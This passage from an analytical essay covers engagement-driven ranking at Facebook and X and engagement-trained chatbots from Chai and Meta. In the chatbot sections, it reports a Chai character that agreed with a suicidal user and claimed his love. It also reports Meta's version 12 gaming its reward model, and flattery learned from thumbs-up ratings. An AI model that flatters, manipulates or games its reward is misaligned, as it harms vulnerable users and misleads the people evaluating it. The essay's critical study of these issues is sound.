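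| Significant comments | 4 | 120 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Total | 214 | 370 | 100 | 1,380 |

The complaint gets fewer than half as many interactions as the puppy post but nearly four times the score. Most of its points come from comments, and the formula gives a six-word insult as many points as a six-word congratulation. The multipliers for closeness narrow the gap, but even if only strangers responded to the complaint and only close friends responded to the puppy post, the complaint would still score higher, by 414 points to 370.

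The real feed was more complicated, because Facebook had to predict the interactions before showing someone a post, and it used thousands of other signals. But a post that seemed likely to start an argument had a large advantage over one that people would merely like.

Facebook's surveys did not detect this. Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the note mentions no questions about the content of posts or comments. A long comment may have been a good sign of a meaningful exchange in 2017, when few people had a reason to provoke long comments. The feed then began rewarding such comments, which gave publishers and politicians a reason to provoke them.

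### The price of an angry reaction

Most of the public criticism after the leak concerned the angry emoji. Facebook had introduced reactions as alternatives to the like button, and Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, traced how much each angry reaction counted:

| Period | Value in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018, after a cut | 4 |
| 2020, until September | 1.5 |
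| From September 2020 | 0 |

In 2017 Facebook told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes", when each one counted five times as much as a like. Around then, an employee warned colleagues that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." Two years later the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality political news, political misinformation and anti-vaccine posts. In 2019 staff proposed giving different reactions different weights, but Facebook dropped the plan at the last minute.

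Before the company finally settled on a weight of zero, it also considered 0.5. According to Metz, staff asked the communications department which value would be more "externally defendable". The weight was still secret, so the possibility that outsiders would learn of it seems to have had some influence.

After Facebook changed the weight of the angry reaction, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook was unaffected. That change may not explain the whole effect, because Facebook adjusted other weights at about the same time. It raised the weight of "love" and "sad" reactions to two likes each and stopped counting single-character comments.

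The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love had far more influence on the feed. Merrill and Oremus report weekly figures from 2020 that support this: 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. At five points per reaction, anger would have supplied under 2% of the points from those three buttons. The claim that Facebook gave angry reactions five points is therefore true but somewhat misleading about the feed as a whole. However, the angry reactions were concentrated on the worst posts, whose reach the company needed to limit.

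### What staff, publishers and parties reported

The new metric succeeded by some measures. It slowed the fall in comments and had a mostly positive effect on the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close friends and relatives more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. It is less clear whether time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Hagey and Horwitz write that it did, whereas Metz cites a 2019 research note according to which people spent more time looking at their feeds during 2018.

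The problems also appeared within the first year. In surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts, junk science and gross images. Peretti had no access to the weights and relied on how posts from BuzzFeed and other publishers had performed. BuzzFeed also had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and found the same pattern in a check of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

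Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same thing. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and said they felt trapped in negative campaigning. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These were the parties' own accounts, and parties that run negative campaigns have a reason to blame an algorithm. Still, their explanation fits the formula well. If they are right, the change affected what people wrote as well as what Facebook showed.

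In 2019 and 2020, staff worked on fixes. Reshared posts were especially likely to contain misinformation and violent content, so one team proposed removing the boost for posts that Facebook expected long chains of people to reshare. Early tests on political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, asked Zuckerberg to extend it. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, short for meaningful social interactions, was supposed to represent users' well-being, but it had become a reason to reject a change that might have improved their well-being.

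A former member of Facebook's integrity staff who worked on harmful content told Platformer, in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, that some internal posts in the leaked documents are much more credible than others, and the redacted names make it hard to know which. A Facebook spokesman said that partisan divisions in the US had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

### The 2020 election experiments

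The best evidence on whether the feed changes people's politics comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta, Facebook's parent company, around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months from late September 2020, they gave a random group a feed with the newest posts first, while the rest kept the ranked feed.

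People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, as critics of the ranking would expect, but they also saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. Their views on political issues, their feelings about the other party and their political knowledge did not change significantly.

A companion experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), tested something closer to the 2018 change by removing reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events. Again, the researchers detected no change in polarization.

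These large randomized experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a few months of engagement ranking makes the average American user more extreme. They are less informative about the complaints from Poland and Spain, because each experiment changed what individual users saw while publishers and parties kept writing for everyone else's ranked feed. If ranking makes politics nastier by changing what politicians post, people with a chronological feed would see those posts too.

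The ranked feed had also changed between 2018 and late 2020. Facebook had already limited the boost for reshared political posts and was removing the angry reaction from the ranking formula just as the experiments began. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, add that the company made emergency ranking changes around the election that reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed. Because of these changes, the comparison might have given different results two years earlier.

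### Time-spent goals in court

More of Meta's internal targets became public in 2026, when juries heard claims that its platforms had harmed young people. In the first major trial, in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman, KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child. She sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google's YouTube, but TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

Zuckerberg had told Congress that Instagram employees had no goals to increase the time people spent on the app. KGM's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors documents that seemed to contradict this. In a 2015 email, Zuckerberg set a goal of raising time spent by 12% in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). KVIA, a Texas broadcaster, described a 2022 document on Instagram's "milestones" that projected average daily use would rise from 40 minutes in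 2023 to 46 in 2026. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had also written of a personal "stretch goal" to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent.

Some of the documents concerned children below Instagram's minimum age of 13. According to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), they included goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram. A 2020 document showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep returning to Facebook.

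Zuckerberg testified that he had stopped giving teams goals for time spent, and that people naturally use a valuable product more. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that most of the documents focusing on time spent dated from 2017 or 2018. Zuckerberg also disputed that the later milestones were goals. A forecast does differ from a goal, because it becomes a product target only if managers judge a team by it. But an outsider relying on his public statements would not have known that Instagram was still projecting minutes of use per day.

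In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming KGM. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge denied both companies a new trial in June, and both filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). During the trial, the companies' lawyers repeatedly raised Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, while KGM's side focused on design features such as autoplay.

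KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* describes New Mexico's separate case against Meta. In March, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users. In August, a judge found that the company had also created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health and to limit teenagers' monthly use. Meta said it would appeal that ruling.

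A third trial, brought by four states in federal court in Oakland, ended within ten days. Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. About $5 billion of this depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. The settlement also gives an independent auditor access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, state officials would learn much more about Meta's incentives than parents or researchers would.

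The verdicts are weak evidence that a time-spent goal predicts harm. One concerned a single user, the other depended on what Meta had told the public, and neither jury compared companies with and without such goals. Most platforms that sell advertising want more of people's time, so the goal would have surprised few observers. The figures for 10- and 11-year-olds are more informative, because they indicate who was at risk and contradict the official minimum age.

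### What an outsider could have foreseen in 2018

Someone who knew only the announced goal could have predicted that publishers would lose traffic, as Facebook warned. The goal gave little reason to expect more anger and, if anything, suggested a calmer feed. A sceptic might have noticed that arguing is also a social interaction, but could not have known whether Facebook's formula counted arguments as interactions.

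Researchers could easily have tested that suspicion if they had known the weights. They could already see the likes and comments on public posts, so in January 2018 they could have scored a few thousand old posts and read the highest-scoring ones. Many would probably have been arguments. They would have needed the exact numbers, because a plain-language list of the main ranking factors, such as EU law now requires, could include comments and reactions without revealing that one comment counted as much as thirty likes. Even the full table of weights would not have shown how far parties would adapt to it or whether readers' opinions would change. It would also have gone out of date, because Facebook revised the weights several times and by September 2018 was using a different balance in 11 countries.

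Facebook has often defended this secrecy by saying that publishing the details would show people with bad intentions how to manipulate the ranking. The worry is reasonable, but publishers and political parties learned what worked by watching how their own posts performed. Secrecy hindered researchers and ordinary users more, because they had less information to work from.

The internal research would have been the most convincing evidence of harm, because outsiders would not have had to infer the harm from a formula. But most of it did not exist when Facebook announced the change. The user surveys came about six months later, and the memo on negative comments came ten months later. Publishing them promptly would have warned outsiders nearly three years before the leak did, although the new ranking would already have been in use.

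## The published ranking code of Twitter and X

Outsiders saw Facebook's ranking weights only after a leak, but Twitter published its own. On 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter put much of the code behind its "For you" feed on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The company became X that July and released newer versions of the code in 2026. Researchers have separately measured how the feed affects users, so it is possible to compare what people could learn from the code with what they had to find out in other ways.

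### Points for predicted replies

For each tweet that might appear in someone's feed, a model estimated the probability that the person would take each of ten actions, such as liking the tweet or replying to it. The tweet's score was a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i P_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the predicted probability of action $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that Twitter gave it. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for a click through to a profile and 13.5 for a reply. A reply that the tweet's author answered had an additional weight of 75. According to PostEverywhere, a company that sells social media tools, negative feedback such as muting the author had a weight of −74, and reporting the tweet had a weight of −369.

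Suppose the system is choosing between a joke and a jab at a politician, with these invented probabilities:

| Predicted action | Weight | Joke: chance | Joke: points | Jab: chance | Jab: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 | 6% | 0.03 |
| Retweet | 1 | 4% | 0.04 | 3% | 0.03 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.14 | 6% | 0.81 |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | 0.2% | 0.15 | 1% | 0.75 |
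| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.1% | −0.07 | 0.5% | −0.37 |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0 | 0.02% | −0.07 |
| Total | | | 0.35 | | 1.18 |

The jab scores more than three times as high, although this person is much less likely to like it. Nearly all its points come from replies, and hostile replies count as much as friendly ones, as with comments on Facebook.

However, the joke would rank above the jab if the jab's chance of negative feedback rose from 0.5% to 1.7%. An outsider could not tell which case was typical. Likes and replies are public, but mutes and requests to see fewer such tweets are not, and Twitter did not release the trained model that predicted them.

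### What the 2023 release left out

Social Media Today reported that Twitter said it was withholding its training data and "model weights", the numbers a model learns in training. These are separate from the ranking weights in the table above. The release confused some early readers. On 31 March, Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute found the formula above in an accompanying text file. It gives replies far more weight than likes. The next day, a user posted a list in which a like gave a boost of 30, a retweet 20 and a reply only 1. The formula and the list probably describe different stages of the system. Anyone who relied on the user's list would have expected the feed to favour popular tweets over argumentative ones.

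Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, called the formula "Very similar to MSI for FB", meaning Facebook's 2018 metric. Disclosure worked as intended here, because someone who knew how a similar objective had turned out could recognize the resemblance within hours.

The numbers soon changed. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a reply was originally worth 27 retweets, twice the figure in the revised list. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, complains that the company never updated the code after that release, despite Musk's promises. The complaint overlooks the revision, but a single revision still falls far short of the regular updates Musk had offered.

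### An audit from before the release

The most detailed study of what this feed showed people is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected their data between 11 and 27 February 2023, a month before the code was released, and did not use the published code. They recruited 806 American adults through an online crowd-working site, who all said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

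Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, as a chronological feed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order. They judged the emotions of each tweet's author and reported their own, rated political tweets for partisanship and hostility, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets.

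The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
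| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Overall, though, participants valued tweets from the ranked feed only slightly more than those from the chronological feed, and they valued the ranked feed's political tweets less.

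Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty collected. Its tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the ranked feed, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without narrowing people's feeds in this way. However, Twitter could have chosen from far more than twenty tweets. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured their feeds at only one moment.

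The audit also tested whether people can predict a feed's effects from its incentives, because the researchers registered five hypotheses in advance. They knew that the feed rewarded engagement but could not have read the weights. Based on that knowledge and earlier research, they predicted that the feed would show tweets that were more emotional, more partisan and more hostile, and that it would worsen users' feelings about political opponents. The results supported these four predictions.

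Their fifth hypothesis was that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms use A/B tests to find feeds that bring people back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. In this case, knowing roughly what the ranking formula rewarded gave better predictions than reasoning from the platform's likely goal of retention.

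### Experiments on users' opinions

Reactions to single tweets may fade within minutes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested longer exposure with a browser tool that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded, so the experiment did not depend on X's ranking team. For ten days, the tool moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity higher in some of the 1,256 participants' feeds and lower in others', without removing any posts.

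People who saw more of these posts felt about two points colder towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer felt about two points warmer, according to Northeastern Global News. The effect is small, but the tool moved only one type of post, so the experiment gives much clearer evidence about hostile content than a comparison of two whole feeds.

In a larger experiment, published in Nature as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared the complete feeds. They randomly assigned active American users (4,965, according to Nature Asia) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative on current issues. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider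 important, and 5.5 points more likely to believe that the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable.

Turning the algorithm off had little effect. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* explains that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. There was no effect on which party people identified with. The difference between turning the algorithm on and off may partly explain why the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no change in political attitudes, since they removed the ranked feed for people who had used it for years. Differences between the platforms could also explain it.

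Someone who read the 2023 weights could have predicted more arguments, but would have struggled to predict a conservative shift, because none of the main weights refers to politics. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from a German media research institute, suggests that the shift could arise because populist and right-wing accounts attract a disproportionate share of reactions. A model trained to predict reactions may then learn to favour those accounts without any programmer telling it to. This is plausible, but the institute did not measure the effect, and other parts of the system that X kept private could also be responsible.

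### The 2026 releases

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish X's new ranking code within seven days and to repeat this every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. The code appeared on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. It described a new ranking model based on Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. But the release left out the weights, according to Tech Labari's *What You Need To Know About X's New Algorithm*, so it disclosed less about the objective than the 2023 release had. A May version, described in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), added a pipeline that outsiders could run, with a small demonstration model.

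X finally published the weights in use on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them, and some can be set beside those from 2023:

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Copying a post's link to share it now has a weight of 20, the highest among the common actions.

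People soon divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. The weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will report or like the post, and reports are on average more than a thousand times less probable than likes. So for a typical post, predicted reports subtract less than half of what predicted likes add.

The weights are also only part of the calculation. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions and then five adjustments to the total. One adjustment multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, and another lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. When the viewer and an author follow each other, X raises the reply weight for the author's original posts from 5 to 20.

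X also published the code for training its ranking model, but not the numbers the live model has learned. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, also lists as missing the advertising auction, some of the prompts given to an AI system called Grox, and the original values of several cutoffs, which X replaced with 9.99.

### What publication added

Only the code showed that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and that X had since reduced this to 10 times. An experiment could show that the feed favoured angry tweets, but it would have been very unlikely to find these weights. The code also helps to explain the audit's results, since a formula that rewards replies so heavily is likely to favour tweets that people want to argue with.

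Experiments were needed to learn how much angrier readers would feel, whether they would value the political tweets they saw, and whether they would keep following the activists shown to them, because the formula contains none of this information.

Much of the problem could be predicted without the code. Milli and colleagues predicted the anger and hostility from the fact that the feed ranked posts by engagement, then confirmed their prediction with a browser extension. Publishing the code therefore added less to the forecast than its defenders might hope. It mainly made the forecast more precise by identifying a particular weight as a likely cause.

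Critics object that a single release goes out of date and mostly serves as publicity, and X's record supports them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* warned in 2023 that platforms change their weights frequently, so the published table would be useful only if Twitter kept it current. According to Hutchinson, Musk kept citing the 2023 code as proof of X's openness even though it was incomplete. Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the published code. In July 2026 Musk promised to let independent reviewers check this.

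The August weights may already be out of date too. *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (Tom's Guide, 20 October) reported two changes to the ranking. *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that X is developing models that better predict how long people will view a post and whether they will finish reading it.

Even so, an old or partial release can give auditors something specific to test. If the weight on replies was a major cause of the anger that Milli and colleagues found, repeating their audit under the August weights should show a smaller gap in anger between the ranked and chronological feeds. The gap should shrink least for posts by people who follow each other, because replies to those posts still count 40 times as much as likes. Without the published weights, auditors would not know to examine those posts separately. The result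 would only be suggestive, because X has changed much else since 2023.

The October change suggests another test. The Knight Institute was glad that the 2023 formula did not appear to predict how long people would pause on a tweet, because rewarding pauses would promote "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". By August 2026 each predicted second of viewing earned 0.004 points, so 125 seconds counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. If X now gives viewing time more influence, auditors can use browser tools to check whether it promotes more of this content, without waiting for X's next release or for the data access that EU law promises researchers.

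## Social chatbots trained for longer conversations

A chatbot writes new text for each user, so rewarding it for engagement affects what it tells people, whereas a social media feed only chooses which existing posts to show. Two companies have published details of how they trained chatbots for engagement. Chai Research, whose app hosts chatbot characters that users create, described its methods in March 2023. Meta published a paper in March 2026 on the AI characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Both papers name engagement as the goal.

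### How Chai turned behaviour into labels

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. Chai's chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the company had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. To improve it, Chai trained a reward model. It did not pay people to compare replies, and took its labels from what users did:

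- If a user left the conversation, the last reply (or the last few) counted as bad and all the earlier ones as good.
- If a user pressed the button for a different reply, the first one counted as bad.
- The app asked for a rating of one to four stars on 5% of replies.

The chatbot wrote four candidate replies at each turn, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N selection, does not change the chatbot itself.

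Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she feels worthless. The chatbot suggests calling her sister, and she closes the app to do so. Under the first rule, that suggestion counts as a bad reply, just as if she had left out of boredom, while a reply that kept her chatting for another hour would count as good.

### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai compared each reward model with the same chatbot without one, on live users. With 12 million training examples, a reward model that predicted whether the conversation would continue made the average conversation 51% longer. One that predicted whether users would ask for a different reply made it 21% longer. The researchers then ran a thirty-day test with new users:

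| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

When Chai rewarded replies that people accepted, conversations barely lengthened, but retention rose about twice as much as when it rewarded continuation. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference is probably real. An outsider who knew only that Chai wanted "engagement" could not have known which of these signals it was using.

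Of 531,044 conversations on one day in October 2022, half ended within ten messages, but 1.2% ran past 500 and 0.1% past 5,000. Because a few very long conversations can distort an average, the researchers reasonably calculated average length only from conversations of up to 100 messages. However, this excluded more than 6,000 conversations of over 500 messages, and any user who had become dependent on the chatbot would most likely have had one of these.

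The paper also reveals part of Chai's revenue model. Users who did not pay could send at most 70 messages a day, and enough of them used all 70 in one conversation to produce a visible spike in the data. Longer conversations therefore brought free users closer to the point of paying. Chai also carried advertising, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which audited how Chai and similar apps respond when users say goodbye.

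### The death in Belgium

The month the paper appeared, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died after conversations on Chai's app. *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) is based on an interview with the widow of the man, a health researcher in his thirties whom the newspaper calls Pierre. He had become extremely anxious about the climate over about two years. A year before his death, well before he found the app, his wife had urged him to go to an emergency department, where a psychiatrist saw no reason to keep him.

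In his last six weeks he talked morning and evening with a chatbot character named Eliza. La Libre read the conversations and found that the chatbot almost always went along with his reasoning and never contradicted him. It told him that he loved it more than he loved his wife. When he shared suicidal thoughts, it did not try to dissuade him, according to Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven*.

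His widow withheld the date of his death, but both accounts place it a few weeks before La Libre's report, which The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023) dates to late March. He had therefore probably started talking to Eliza by early February, before Chai published its paper, and may also have died before it was published, so the paper came too late to serve as a warning in this case.

The man's widow and his psychiatrist both believe he would still be alive without the chatbot. They may be right, but nobody can establish that from one case. It is even harder to attribute his death to the reward model, because Chai tested several versions at a time and none of these reports identifies the one he used. A chatbot without engagement training might also have agreed with him, since language models can be sycophantic before any training on feedback.

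Chai did accept responsibility for the chatbot's general character. Its co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice (*He Would Still Be Here*, 2023) that it would be wrong to blame the makers of GPT-J, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. After hearing of the death, the company added a message that points users to help when they mention suicide. Vice could still get dangerous answers when it tested the app afterwards.

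### What Chai counted as safe

Chai published two papers on safety in the following months. In the first, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, argue that moderation can be good for business. They gave new users one of five chatbots and counted how many returned after thirty days. An automatic classifier scored the replies for safety:

| Chatbot | Safety score | Retention against baseline |
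|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.5% | – |
| Further training on safer books | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Same, plus users' suggested replies, safe ones only | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Same, plus all users' suggested replies | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| Same as the row above, with a filter on its output | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The filter improved both safety and retention, which supports the company's argument. But the least safe chatbot kept more users than the safest one, so a team judged only on retention would have picked the least safe one over the safest.

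The second paper, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), measured safety as the share of words in conversations that appear on a list covering hate, self-harm, sex and violence. By that measure, the app had become safer since its launch in May 2022. But a word list can't detect a chatbot that agrees with a despairing man or tells him that he loves it more than his wife, so Chai could have truthfully reported an improving safety score while those conversations were going on.

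### Meta's repeated cycle

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's characters. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight between then and April 2025. Each went through roughly the same cycle:

1. Meta collects recent conversations, filters them for privacy and safety, and removes near-duplicates.
2. Trained annotators compare two replies to the same conversation and choose the more engaging one.
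3. Engineers train a reward model on these choices. They also train smaller models to predict what users will do, for example whether they will write again within ten minutes.
4. The chatbot learns from the highest-scoring of several candidate replies, then goes through reinforcement learning against the reward model.
5. After offline tests, Meta typically gives the new version to 10% of users for a week and compares them with another 10% who have the current one.

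A version's success depends on two measures. "Engagement breadth" is the average share of periods in the test week, presumably days, in which a user engages at all. "Engagement depth" is the average amount of engagement among those who do. The paper gives formulas for both but no unit for depth, which could be messages, minutes or something else.

Seven of the eight public versions raised both breadth and depth. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. The largest gain in depth was 19.4%. Some of the improvement came from new features. Letting users ask for pictures added 1.7% to breadth in version 9, and version 10, whose characters could send pictures unprompted, added another 2.1%.

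Version 12 was the exception, with almost no change in breadth and a 2.9% fall in depth. The reward model had scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, well above the usual range. The chatbot had learned to write replies that the reward model scored highly but users did not like better. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning. In a separate study of "Love" reactions on the Meta AI chatbot, Han and colleagues had found that reward scores predicted these reactions very well. Version 12 shows that such scores can mislead auditors once a company has optimized heavily for them.

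### What Meta reported on safety and sycophancy

Meta's safety process includes automatic checks on characters and messages, and testers who try to provoke bad behaviour before each release. The paper's main results do not say how often unsafe replies got through. They do include several measures of tone and willingness to help:

| Measure | First version | Version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmless request (users' conversations) | over 20% | under 5% |
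| Preachy tone | about 25% | under 18% |
| Positive sentiment | about 45% | about 60% |
| Cooperative replies | under 60% | over 80% |

These figures could mean that the chatbot has stopped lecturing people needlessly, or that it has become more likely to tell them what they want to hear. None of the paper's response measures tests for sycophancy.

The researchers found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learns to reward flattery. They compare this with the sycophancy in ChatGPT. Partly for this reason, they kept predictions of user behaviour out of reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank candidate replies for training. This was a sensible precaution, but without a sycophancy score, readers can't tell whether it was enough.

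### What a careful reader could have predicted

A careful reader of Chai's paper would have had good reason to expect replies that make it harder to end a conversation. The form those replies would take is less clear, because a chatbot can keep people talking by agreeing with them or annoying them.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested something very similar four months later. They had BlenderBot, an older Meta chatbot, write 20 candidate replies and kept the one that a classifier thought most likely to get an answer. Controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5% and unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Human judges liked these replies no better than the ordinary ones. Selecting for replies that would get a joyful answer of at least five words instead cut controversial replies to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%. (All the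 percentages are multiples of a half, which suggests about 200 replies per version, so the smaller differences may be noise.)

Pang and colleagues cite Chai's paper and warn that engagement metrics have negative consequences, so at least one group of its readers foresaw a kind of failure. However, they warned of provocation, whereas La Libre described a chatbot that agreed too much. Jason Weston of Meta worked on both the Pang study and *CharacterFlywheel*, which still used predictions of whether a user would write again to help choose training replies.

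Meta's paper gives reason to predict that its characters would be warmer and more compliant, and that they would flatter users if the company ever relied more on thumbs-up ratings. The paper came out almost a year after the last version it describes, so that version's first users could not have consulted it.

Neither company reported how many of its users were vulnerable or how its chatbot treated them, so readers of the two papers could not have estimated how often a failure would occur. Chai did release the models and anonymized conversations behind its paper. Researchers could use the reward model to score pairs of replies to a distressed user and check whether the reply that keeps the person talking scores higher.

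### Valued conversations and compulsive ones

The companies' defence is that people return to conversations they value. William Beauchamp, Chai's other co-founder, told Vice that the company was trying to minimize harm and "maximize what users get from the app". Chai's thirty-day test gives this defence some support, since the signal closest to satisfaction improved retention more than the signal closest to time spent. Meta's characters also violated their creators' instructions less often while engagement rose, with the rate falling from 26.6% to 5.8% by version 8.

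Retention isn't conclusive, though, because people also return to habits they would like to break. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured "liking" and "wanting" separately. They adjusted an open model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging it was, and each week they reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, the study's proxy for wanting.

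In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, this lead had shrunk to 4 points, while sadness at parting had grown. Across all versions, 45% of people came to both like and want the AI more, but 23% came to want it more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking AI made this second pattern more common, with about one extra case for every 23 people exposed to it. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Because the researchers scheduled the sessions, the trial cannot show whether anyone would have lost control of their use.

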